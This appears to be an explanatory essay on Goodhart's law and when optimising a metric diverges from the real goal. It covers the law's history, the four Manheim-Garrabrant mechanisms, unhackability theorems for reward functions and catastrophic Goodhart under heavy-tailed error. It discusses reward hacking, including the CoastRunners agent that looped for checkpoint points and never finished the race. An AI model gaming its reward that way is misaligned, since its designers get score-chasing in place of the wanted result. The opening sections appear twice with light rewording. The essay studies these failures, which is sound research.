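# When the measure is the goal: tasks where strong optimisation of a metric does not diverge from what is wanted

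## Goodhart's law and the cases that seem to escape it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people start optimising it. The usual examples are schools that teach to the test and hospitals that meet waiting-time targets by making patients wait where the time isn't counted. Researchers in artificial intelligence have also taken up the law, because training a system means optimising a number that is rarely what its developers want.

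A few tasks seem to escape Goodhart's law. A chess program that wins more games is better at winning chess games, and it is hard to see how optimising for wins could make it worse at that. Whether such tasks are real exceptions depends partly on which of the law's several versions one uses.

### From a footnote to a proverb

In 1970, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate a demand-for-money function, an equation that uses incomes and interest rates to predict how much money people hold. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used that stability to argue for lifting its direct limits on lending. It reasoned that if the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, it could control that demand with interest rates alone. The Bank made the change in 1971, and within two years broad money (which includes interest-bearing deposits) was growing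 far faster than the equation predicted.

In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) puts much of the blame on the reform itself. It encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank was not using as its main gauge, remained stable throughout. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in most other developed countries, where the equation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

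Goodhart stated the law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that any statistical regularity economists have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that these regularities are genuine, but fail because they depend heavily on the institutions operating when economists collected the data.

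The popular form came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the version that most people now quote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), writing about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Both versions replace Goodhart's "regularity" with "measure" and drop his "tend to", which makes the claim much broader.

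### Goal, proxy, divergence

*Don't over-optimize things*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Bob, who is planning a trip for Alice and wants to make it as short as possible. The trip takes 57 minutes if the driver speeds to the helipad, and under 55 if the helicopter picks her up from the nearest open land, with or without the owner's permission. Bob then considers clearing the street for a private jet and having a skydiving instructor jump with Alice onto the roof of the hotel.

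Alice's *goal* is an ordering of the possible trips from worse to better, in which safety, cost and legality presumably count alongside speed. Journey time is the *proxy*, the measurable quantity that Bob optimises instead. At first the two improve together, since a quicker plan is usually a better plan. *Divergence* begins when the proxy keeps improving but the plans stop getting better by Alice's ordering, or get worse. *Optimisation strength* is how far the search pushes the measure beyond what an unselected plan would score. Bob applies very little of it when he compares two taxis, and a lot when he considers every aircraft and rooftop in the city.

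AI researchers can measure this last quantity. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, the researchers have a language model write *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. They compute the statistical distance, in nats, between the answers they keep and the answers the model ordinarily gives. This distance grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so selection optimises the proxy only mildly. Training the model against the proxy goes much further. In early settings such as summarisation, they could typically train to about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching that distance by selection alone would have meant picking the best of roughly 60,000 answers.

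### Four ways for the two to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures into four mechanisms.

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score, so an employer who hires the top scorer on a test is hiring partly for luck on the day.
- Extremal: a relationship that held in the ordinary range fails at the extremes, as with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for.
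- Causal: acting on the system changes the relationship, as when a company picks a windy site and then builds so many windmills there that they alter the wind.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the measure, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" treats the regressional effect as unavoidable for any "inexact metric". The effect is also fairly mild. In the paper's simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. If the goal is also normally distributed and has the same variance as the noise, a candidate who scores 6 points above average on the proxy will, on average, be 3 points above average on the goal. Searching for higher proxy scores will therefore keep finding better candidates, with each extra point on the proxy adding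 an average of half a point on the goal. The other three mechanisms can have worse effects.

### The claim that enough optimisation always harms

A much stronger thesis holds that optimising any proxy hard enough makes results on the real goal worse. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, named this the strong version of Goodhart's law in a November 2022 blog post, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*. His example is overfitting. A researcher who wants a program to label new images correctly can't train it on the test images, so they train it on other images, using an objective that is easier to optimise than accuracy. At first, both the training objective and accuracy on the test images improve. Then test accuracy stalls, and if training continues it often declines, sometimes to a level much worse than if nobody had optimised anything.

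Sohl-Dickstein thinks the pattern extends to schools, markets and elections. One of his examples is the cash bonus for each published paper, which is meant to speed up science but ends up paying for paper mills. He concedes that the examples may be facile. His own toy experiment shows that even in machine learning, a more powerful optimiser sometimes does less damage. When he fits models of different sizes to the same ten data points, a model with 10 parameters can match all ten only by varying wildly everywhere else, whereas a model with 10,000 parameters matches them just as exactly and stays smooth in between.

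*The reverse Goodhart problem*, a forum post, also uses simple algebra to show a logical gap in the thesis. Suppose a goal V and a proxy U agree in familiar circumstances. Maximising U trivially can't raise V by more than maximising V would, but it doesn't follow that V will eventually fall. For any V that falls behind U, we can define another goal, 2U − V, which agrees with U in familiar circumstances just as well as V does and then runs ahead of U by exactly the amount by which V lags. Someone with that goal would be glad to see U maximised. Anyone who predicts decline must therefore be relying on some further fact about the goal and the proxy.

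El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising a measure is merely useless, from a strong version, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* reaches a similar conclusion for discrepancies that are independent of the goal. If extreme discrepancies are rare enough, one can optimise the measure without restraint.

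Other papers attribute the divergence to what the proxy leaves out. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can express the true goal of a general-purpose AI system in mathematics, so every objective will omit something. It argues that an optimiser will then give up arbitrarily large amounts of whatever is missing for arbitrarily small gains in the score. The paper calls the harmful case "a plausible default" but does not claim a universal law. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows formally that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. It also shows that even a crude proxy can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are suitably limited.

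These arguments are serious, but each depends on a condition: the proxy's errors have the wrong distribution, the proxy omits something, or it carries too little information. A measure with no errors and no omissions would meet none of these conditions.

### Three candidates

In three kinds of task, the measure seems to be the goal itself. The first is winning a game such as chess or Go, where the rules determine who has won and the result is not a proxy for anything else. The second is formal verification, where a programmer specifies a precise property that a program must have, and a proof checker (itself a program) accepts only a complete, step-by-step proof that the program has it. The third is performance in an exact simulator, a program whose own behaviour is what matters, so there is no outside reality that it could represent inaccurately.

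In these cases the measure is *constitutive*, meaning that its value defines success at the task, as checkmate defines winning at chess. An *indicative* measure is only evidence of success, as a test score is evidence of learning. *Notes on Targeting* (2023) draws much the same distinction with an example from rugby. Finishing with more points than the other side decides a match, but scoring tries doesn't by itself, because conversions and penalties also count. Waiting times in a hospital's emergency department, by contrast, are indicative. They matter because patients who wait longer are more likely to suffer. When waiting times become a target, hospitals hold patients in ambulances before the clock starts, so the patients wait just as long but part of the delay isn't recorded.

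Whether a measure is constitutive depends on what the person using it wants. A win is constitutive for a player who wants to win, but only indicative for a coach who wants her to understand endgames. Similarly, a verified property is constitutive for someone who wants exactly that property, but only indicative for someone who wants software that never loses their files. A simulator doesn't help if it scores the wrong thing. *Take Goodhart Seriously* retells the well-known case of CoastRunners, a racing game in which an AI agent learned to circle endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards, instead of finishing the race. The game ran exactly as written, but its points were only indicative of what the designers wanted.

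### Counterexamples, or outside the law's scope?

Read literally, the popular wording of Goodhart's law covers every measure, so a single measure that stays good after becoming a target refutes it. Chess players have always aimed to win, and the result of a game is still a perfect measure of who won. On this view, the law is a strong generalisation with real counterexamples, and it makes sense to look for more of them.

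*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) comes close to this position. It argues that human labels and AI judges are only models of correctness, which a strong enough optimiser will eventually game, and that an outcome settled by reality can't be gamed at all. Its experiment compares two ways of choosing the best of N candidate answers. When a check that executes the answers chooses, true quality climbs steadily to 0.83. When a learned judge chooses, true quality peaks near N = 512 and drops to 0.10 by N = 2,048, while the judge's own scores keep rising. The first result is close to guaranteed, because the executing check is "sound", meaning that it doesn't pass wrong answers, so more candidates can only help. The experiment shows what happens when the measure and the goal coincide, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

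Others say that the law never covered these cases. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* argues that the popular wording lost something when it replaced "statistical regularity" with "measure". It says the law concerns policy that relies on proxies for the "internal states of complex systems", which nobody can observe directly. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and this doesn't make temperature a bad measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections was also a very good measure of progress towards eliminating smallpox. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise define the problem as one where the regulator acts on a proxy because incomplete knowledge rules out acting on the goal. A commenter under *The reverse Goodhart problem* says the law's premise is that you can't measure your true goal well, which is why you needed a proxy.

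This is faithful to the 1975 footnote, but it can make the law very hard to refute. Another commenter there maintains that nobody has found a counterexample outside the law's "built in exceptions", one of which is that maximising a proxy is fine if the proxy is close enough to the goal. But if the only test of "close enough" is whether the optimisation went well, no case could refute the law, and nobody could use it to predict when optimisation will go wrong.

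A third commenter proposes repairing the law by treating it as a default. On this reading, a correlation between two quantities under ordinary conditions is, by itself, no reason to expect one under extreme conditions, but for some pairs there is a better reason. The only reason to expect GDP to track human flourishing is that it has done so in the past. Physics explains why an object's mass tracks its count of protons and neutrons, and that link would hold until the optimiser made something like a black hole. The best reason applies to a constitutive measure, which matches the goal by definition. I think this is the most useful of the three readings, but someone still has to judge, case by case, which reasons are good enough.

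## Goodhart's law and the cases that seem to escape it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people start optimising it. The usual examples are schools that teach to the test and hospitals that meet a waiting-time target while their patients wait somewhere the target doesn't cover. Artificial intelligence researchers also use the law, because training a system means optimising a number that is rarely what the developers want.

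A few tasks seem to be exceptions to Goodhart's law. If a chess program's goal is to win games, it is hard to see how increasing its number of wins could make it worse at that goal. Whether such tasks are real exceptions depends partly on which version of the law is used, since there have been several.

### From a footnote to a proverb

In 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate a demand-for-money function, an equation that uses incomes and interest rates to predict how much money people hold. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used this to argue for lifting its direct limits on lending. If the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, then interest rates alone could control it. The Bank made the change in 1971. Within two years, broad money (the definition that includes interest-bearing deposits) was growing far faster than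 the equation predicted.

In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) puts much of the blame on the reform itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much higher interest rates. Eventually, some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank was not using as its main indicator, continued to hold. Goodhart noticed that in most other developed countries, too, the equation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure of money.

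Goodhart stated his law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that any statistical regularity economists have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that these regularities are genuine. They fail because they depend heavily on the institutions operating when economists collected the data.

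The popular form came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now quote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version replaces Goodhart's "regularity" with "measure" and drops "tend to", and both changes widen the claim considerably.

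### Goal, proxy, divergence

*Don't over-optimize things*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Bob, who is planning a trip for Alice and wants to make it as short as possible. The trip takes 57 minutes if the driver speeds to the helipad, and under 55 if the helicopter uses the nearest open land, with or without the owner's permission. Bob then considers clearing the street for a private jet and having a skydiving instructor jump with Alice onto the hotel roof.

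The *goal* is what Alice wants, an ordering of the possible trips from worse to better in which safety, cost and legality presumably count alongside speed. The *proxy* is journey time, the measurable quantity that Bob optimises in place of the goal. At first the two improve together, since a quicker plan is usually better. *Divergence* comes later, when the proxy keeps improving but the plans stop getting better for Alice or start getting worse. *Optimisation strength* is how far the search pushes the proxy beyond what an unselected plan would score. Bob optimises weakly when he compares two taxis, and strongly when he considers every aircraft and rooftop in the city.

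AI researchers can measure this last quantity. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, the researchers have a language model write *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. They then compute a statistical distance, in nats, between the answers they keep and the answers the model ordinarily gives. The distance grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so this kind of selection is a weak form of optimisation. Training the model against the proxy moves its answers much further. In early settings such as summarisation, the researchers could typically train to about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. To reach that distance by selection alone, they would have needed to pick the best of roughly 60,000 answers.

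### Four ways for the two to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures into four mechanisms.

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score, so an employer who hires the top scorer on a test is hiring partly for luck on the day.
- Extremal: a relationship that held in the ordinary range fails at the extremes, as with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limits.
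- Causal: acting on the system changes the relationship, as when a company picks a windy site and then builds so many windmills there that they alter the wind.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the measure, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

They regard the regressional effect as unavoidable for any "inexact metric". It is also fairly mild, whereas the other three mechanisms can have worse effects. In their simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. If the goal is also normally distributed, with the same variance as the noise, a candidate who scores 6 points above average on the proxy will be, on average, 3 points above average on the goal. Selecting for still higher scores will continue to find better candidates on average, but the goal will improve by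 only half as much as the proxy.

### The claim that enough optimisation always harms

The strong version of Goodhart's law claims that optimising any proxy hard enough makes the goal worse. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein named it in a November 2022 blog post, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, which uses overfitting as the model. A researcher wants a program that labels new images correctly but can't train it on the test images, so trains it on other images with a more tractable objective than accuracy. At first, both the training objective and accuracy on the test images improve. Then test accuracy stalls, and with further training it often declines, sometimes to a level much worse than if nobody had optimised anything.

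Sohl-Dickstein thinks the pattern extends to schools, markets and elections. One of his examples is the cash bonus for each published paper, which is meant to speed up science but ends up funding paper mills. He concedes that the examples may be facile. His own toy experiment also complicates the pattern, because it shows that even in machine learning a more powerful optimiser sometimes does less damage. He fits models of different sizes to the same ten data points. A model with 10 parameters can fit all ten only by behaving wildly everywhere else, whereas a model with 10,000 parameters fits them just as easily and stays smooth in between.

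The thesis also has a logical gap, which *The reverse Goodhart problem*, a forum post, shows with simple algebra. Suppose a goal V and a proxy U agree in familiar circumstances. Maximising U trivially can't raise V by more than maximising V would, but it doesn't follow that V will eventually fall. For any V that falls behind U, the goal 2U − V agrees with U just as well in familiar circumstances, and then runs ahead of U by exactly the amount by which V lags. Anyone who predicts decline must therefore rely on some further fact about the goal and the proxy.

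El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* reaches a similar conclusion for errors that are independent of the goal. If extreme errors are rare enough, one can optimise the measure without restraint.

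Other papers attribute the problem to what the proxy leaves out. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can express the true goal of a general-purpose AI system in mathematics, so every objective will omit something, and an optimiser will give up arbitrarily large amounts of whatever is missing for arbitrarily small gains in the score. It doesn't claim that this is a universal law, but calls the harmful case "a plausible default". *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows formally that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. It also shows that even a crude proxy can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are suitably limited.

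These arguments are serious, but each depends on a condition: the errors have the wrong shape, the proxy omits something, or it carries too little information. A measure with no errors or omissions would meet none of these conditions.

### Three candidates

In three kinds of task, the measure seems to be the goal itself. The first is winning a game such as chess or Go, where the rules determine who has won and the result is not a proxy for anything else. The second is formal verification, where a programmer writes down a precise property that a program must have, and a proof checker (itself a program) accepts only a complete, step-by-step proof that the program has it. The third is performance in an exact simulator, a program whose own behaviour is the domain of interest, so there is no outside reality for it to misrepresent.

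In all of these cases the measure is *constitutive*, meaning that its value defines success at the task, as checkmate defines winning at chess. A test score, by contrast, is an *indicative* measure of learning, because it is only evidence that someone has learned. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the goal's ordering of outcomes. By that definition a constitutive measure can't be misspecified, because it defines the ordering.

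*Notes on Targeting* (2023) makes much the same distinction, starting with rugby. The side with more points wins the match, and tries alone don't settle that because conversions and penalties count too. Waiting times in a hospital's emergency department, by contrast, are worth watching because patients who wait longer are more likely to suffer. When waiting times become a target, patients wait in ambulances before the clock starts, so they wait just as long but the figures leave out the delay.

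Whether a measure is constitutive or only indicative depends on what a person wants. A win is constitutive for a player who wants to win, but only indicative for a coach who wants her to understand endgames. Similarly, a verified property is constitutive for someone who wants exactly that property, but only indicative for someone who wants software that never loses their files. A simulator doesn't help if it computes the wrong score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* retells the case of CoastRunners, a racing game in which an AI agent learned to loop endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards, and never finished the race. The game ran exactly as programmed, but its points were only indicative of what the agent's designers wanted.

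### Counterexamples, or outside the law's scope?

Read literally, the popular wording applies to every measure, so a single measure that remains good after becoming a target refutes it. Chess players have always aimed to win, and the result of a game is still a perfect measure of who won. On this reading, the law is a strong generalisation with real counterexamples, and it makes sense to look for more of them.

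*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) comes close to this position. It argues that human labels and AI judges are only models of correctness, which a strong enough optimiser will eventually game, whereas no optimiser can game an outcome that reality settles. Its experiment compares two ways of choosing the best of N candidate answers. With a check that executes the answers, true quality climbs steadily to 0.83 as N grows. With a learned judge, true quality peaks near N = 512 and falls to 0.10 by N = 2,048, while the judge's scores keep rising. The first result is close to guaranteed, because the executing check is "sound", meaning that it doesn't pass wrong answers, so extra candidates should only help. The experiment shows what happens when the measure and the goal coincide, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

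The opposing view is that the law never covered these cases. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* argues that the popular wording lost something by replacing "statistical regularity" with "measure". On its account, the law concerns policy that relies on proxies for the "internal states of complex systems", which nobody can observe directly. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and this doesn't make temperature a bad measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of infections is likewise a very good measure of progress towards eliminating smallpox. Manheim and Garrabrant build a similar assumption into their definitions, where the regulator acts on a proxy because incomplete knowledge rules out acting on the goal. A commenter under *The reverse Goodhart problem* argues that the law's premise is that you can't measure your true goal well, which is why you needed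 a proxy.

This is faithful to the 1975 footnote, but it can make the law very hard to refute. Another commenter there claims that nobody has found a counterexample outside the law's "built in exceptions", one of which is that maximising a proxy is fine if it is close enough to the goal. If the only test of "close enough" is whether the optimisation went well, the law can't be refuted and is also useless as a warning.

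A third commenter suggests treating the law as a default. A correlation between two quantities under ordinary conditions is not, by itself, a reason to expect them to move together under extreme ones, but sometimes there is a better reason. GDP and human flourishing are linked only by past correlation. Physics links an object's mass to its count of protons and neutrons, and that link would hold until the optimiser made something like a black hole. A constitutive measure is linked to its goal by definition. This reading allows for exceptions to the law, though someone still has to judge, case by case, which reasons are good enough.

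*Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives a more practical reason to doubt that the exceptions exist. It argues that every verifier (the program, person or model that assigns the score) is in practice a proxy with irreducible error, so optimising hard against it harms the true objective. But the paper's own bound leaves room for exceptions. If the reward's size is at most C, and ε limits the statistical distance between outcomes as the verifier represents them and outcomes as they are, then true expected reward falls short of measured reward by at most C√(2ε). With C = 1 and ε = 0.02 the shortfall can't exceed 0.2, and with ε = 0 it disappears. The argument therefore depends on ε never being zero, which is plausible for a learned judge but much less obvious for a program that checks for checkmate.

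The disagreement matters in practice for measures that are nearly right. If chess is a counterexample to a law about proxies, someone designing a measure of research quality might hope to approach the same safety by removing flaws one at a time. But if chess never involved a proxy, its long record of successful optimisation is no evidence about what happens when a measure with one remaining flaw is optimised.

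## The conditions under which a proxy can be optimised without limit

A constitutive measure is safe to optimise because it ranks things in the same order as the goal. Other measures might do so too, so the question is how closely a proxy's ranking must match the goal's.

### Agreement in order

The *reachable set* is everything an optimiser could produce. If the proxy and the goal rank all the items in that set in the same order, a higher score always means a better result, so even an unlimited search ends at the best item available.

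This condition covers only the outcomes an optimiser can reach, so a proxy can be safe for one optimiser and unsafe for a stronger one. For example, journey time was a good proxy when Bob was comparing taxis, but it stopped being one once he could order helicopters.

Chance makes the condition harder to meet. An optimiser that can't fully control the outcome has to choose a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, and each policy can lead to several outcomes with different probabilities. Optimisers usually compare policies by their average score, which depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order.

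Suppose a player in a game decided on points must choose between two final moves. Move A wins by 1 point for certain. Move B wins by 40 with probability 0.6 and loses by 10 with probability 0.4. The expected margin of B is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 10 = 20, against 1 for A, so a program that maximises expected margin plays B. It gives up a certain win and accepts a 40% chance of losing, even though every win has a higher margin than every loss.

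The reversal can happen even when the two measures rank final outcomes identically, so it doesn't depend on "winning" treating all wins alike while margin separates them. Suppose a player values a 10-point loss at 0, a 1-point win at 0.9 and a 40-point win at 1. She ranks the three results as margin does, but A is worth 0.9 to her and B only 0.6 on average. Two measures rank every possible gamble alike only if one is a rescaling of the other, as Fahrenheit is of Celsius. When chance is involved, then, the proxy and the goal have to agree about policies, and agreement about final outcomes doesn't guarantee that.

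### Proxies that never reverse the goal

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define hackability formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, chooses from a finite number of actions, and collects rewards as it goes. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if switching from some policy π in the set to another, π′, raises the value under one reward function and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, they are *unhackable*.

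An unhackable pair of reward functions is uninteresting if the two are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all policies alike, or if one is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The paper's main question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist. Ties could allow some, because a change of policy that raises one value and leaves the other unchanged doesn't count as a reversal.

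The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This pair is unhackable. To raise its score, the robot must clean more of the two rewarded rooms, and the most it can lose in exchange is one clean kitchen, which is worth no more than the gain. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth 2.

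A proxy can also ignore differences in value. If the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable, since any two rooms together are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, though they are worth only 2.5. Skalse and colleagues draw from such cases the rule of thumb that it is safe to leave details out if all of them together matter less than any one of the details left in.

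Even when an unhackable proxy is available, it may not reward everything that is wanted. The first proxy gives its top score of 2 to a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom, whether or not it cleans the kitchen. Optimising for that score does no harm, but it gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen, and a robot that already cleans all three rooms could stop cleaning the kitchen without lowering its score. Equivalence is a stronger condition, because it ensures that the policy with the highest score is also the best policy.

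### What happens when the agent can randomise

The first proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and leave the other rooms alone. This policy averages 0.5 in both score and true value. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but has a true value of 1. The coin toss therefore scores higher despite its lower true value, which makes the pair hackable.

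Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their Theorem 1 shows that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on it must be equivalent on it. Roughly, a set is open if one can slightly adjust the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any direction, without leaving the set. The set of all policies meets the theorem's condition, and the theorem assumes nothing about how the environment responds to actions.

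The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then stick to whichever policy the coin selects. Take two unhackable reward functions, neither trivial. They share a best policy and a worst policy, and the agent can achieve any value in between by mixing the two. Suppose some other policy lies 30% of the way from worst to best under the first reward function and 50% of the way under the second. A mixture that plays the best policy 40% of the time is then better than this policy under the first reward function and worse under the second, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. Every policy must therefore lie at the same percentage under both reward functions, so they rank all policies alike.

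This argument doesn't work for an agent that chooses each action using only its current state. In a corridor, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" should mean picking a direction and keeping to it, but an agent that can't remember its choice would wander back and forth. For such agents, the proof uses *visit counts*, the average discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. If two such sums never disagree on an open set, they must rank all policies the same way.

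Ignoring bad policies doesn't help, because the policies whose value is within some small amount of the best also contain an open set, so Theorem 1 still applies. It applies for the same reason to policies that are nearly deterministic but explore occasionally.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Theorem 2 in the same paper states that every reward function has another that is non-trivial, unhackable with it and not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the original reward function towards one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. The pair must tie before its ranking reverses, and the reward function at that point is the one required. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in the theorem, which fails if all the visit counts lie on a single line, as they do when there are only two policies. If the original reward function ranks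 one of the two above the other, any non-trivial proxy must either agree with that ranking or reverse it.

Theorem 2 has limited practical use. Its construction starts from the true reward function, so it doesn't help someone who can't write that function down. Many learning systems also choose actions with probabilities that training adjusts continuously, so Theorem 1 applies to them. For these systems, the only non-trivial proxies with a guarantee are those that rank every policy exactly as the goal does.

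### Hackable doesn't mean hacked

The lack of a guarantee is a much weaker finding than a prediction of failure. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they describe their definition as arguably too strict. One reason is that it treats the two reward functions symmetrically, so a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value is enough to make a pair hackable, even if no optimiser would ever find it. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would rank that policy badly.

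Other researchers use a looser test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Many proxies that fail the strict test would pass this one, because a reversal somewhere in the policy set no longer disqualifies them. But passing only means that the final policy does at least as well as the reference policy, and the true reward may still have peaked and then declined during optimisation.

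The size of a reversal matters too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the ordering test to a model of the environment instead of a reward function. It proves the counterpart of Theorem 1: on any policy set that contains an open set, two such models either rank the policies alike or reverse some pair, unless one of them makes all policies equal. It also bounds the size of the reversals. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the agent plans with an effective horizon of up to 11 steps, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most 0.01 (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). The paper's formula then guarantees that no two policies are ranked in opposite orders by the model and reality with a gap of more than 1 unit of total reward in both. To keep the same guarantee for 101 steps, the model's error must be a hundred times smaller.

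### Measures with random error

Whether stronger optimisation eventually makes results worse depends on the errors in the measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a candidate's score is its true value plus an error. If an optimiser keeps only candidates that score above a threshold, raising the threshold makes the optimisation stronger.

If the error is independent of the true value, this kind of selection is never worse, on average, than picking at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, includes a short proof. Among candidates whose error is +2, a threshold of 10 removes those with a true value below 8, which cannot lower the group's average true value. The same reasoning applies to every other size of error, and so to the whole pool. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post that tries to build a simple model of Goodhart's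 law, starts from the same observation.

How much the selection helps depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Normally distributed errors are *light-tailed*, meaning that large ones become rare very quickly. Fewer than 1% of those above 4 standard deviations exceed 5. A very high score is therefore unlikely to be all error, because an error that large is much less probable than a moderate error combined with a good candidate. With *heavy-tailed* errors, large ones become rare much more slowly. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³, for example, about half of the errors above 4 exceed 5, and 97% of those above 100 exceed 101. An enormous score is then most likely to come from an ordinary candidate with an enormous error.

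Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a theorem for each case, assuming that the error and the true value are independent.

- Light-tailed error: suppose that, as t grows, an error above t becomes vanishingly unlikely to exceed t + 1 as well. If true values have a finite average and no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates then grows without limit as the threshold rises.
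- Heavy-tailed error: suppose that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for it, and that large true values are rarer than large errors by more than a factor proportional to their size. The average true value of the selected candidates then falls back to the average of the whole pool.

They call the second result "catastrophic Goodhart". The optimiser ends up with enormous scores and candidates no better than random ones.

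If both the measure's error and the goal are heavy-tailed, the effect of strong selection depends on which tail is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers approaches 1, so the measure gets better as selection gets stricter. When the error is heavy-tailed and the goal has an upper limit, they suggest that even a good measure is safe only under surprisingly weak selection. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selection shouldn't be stricter than the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

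Problems can also appear only under very strong selection. In one worked case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, the spread of the errors is only 1/256 of the spread of the goal. The measure works well until the optimiser selects about one candidate in four million, after which harder selection makes the outcome worse. Testing the measure on a few thousand candidates would not reveal this.

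Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, the problem can occur even if the optimiser stays close to its ordinary behaviour, as measured by the statistical distance in nats described earlier. A policy can behave normally almost all the time and, with a small probability c/t, produce an output that scores above t. This raises the average score by roughly c, and as t grows the distance from ordinary behaviour shrinks towards zero. Putting an upper limit on the score prevents this but can create a new error. Trading profits, for example, really are heavy-tailed, and a capped reward would give a trading program no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

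### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* predicts that it will fail for plans, because ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate. The paper mentions formal proofs as a possible exception, since a very good proof can still be easy to check.

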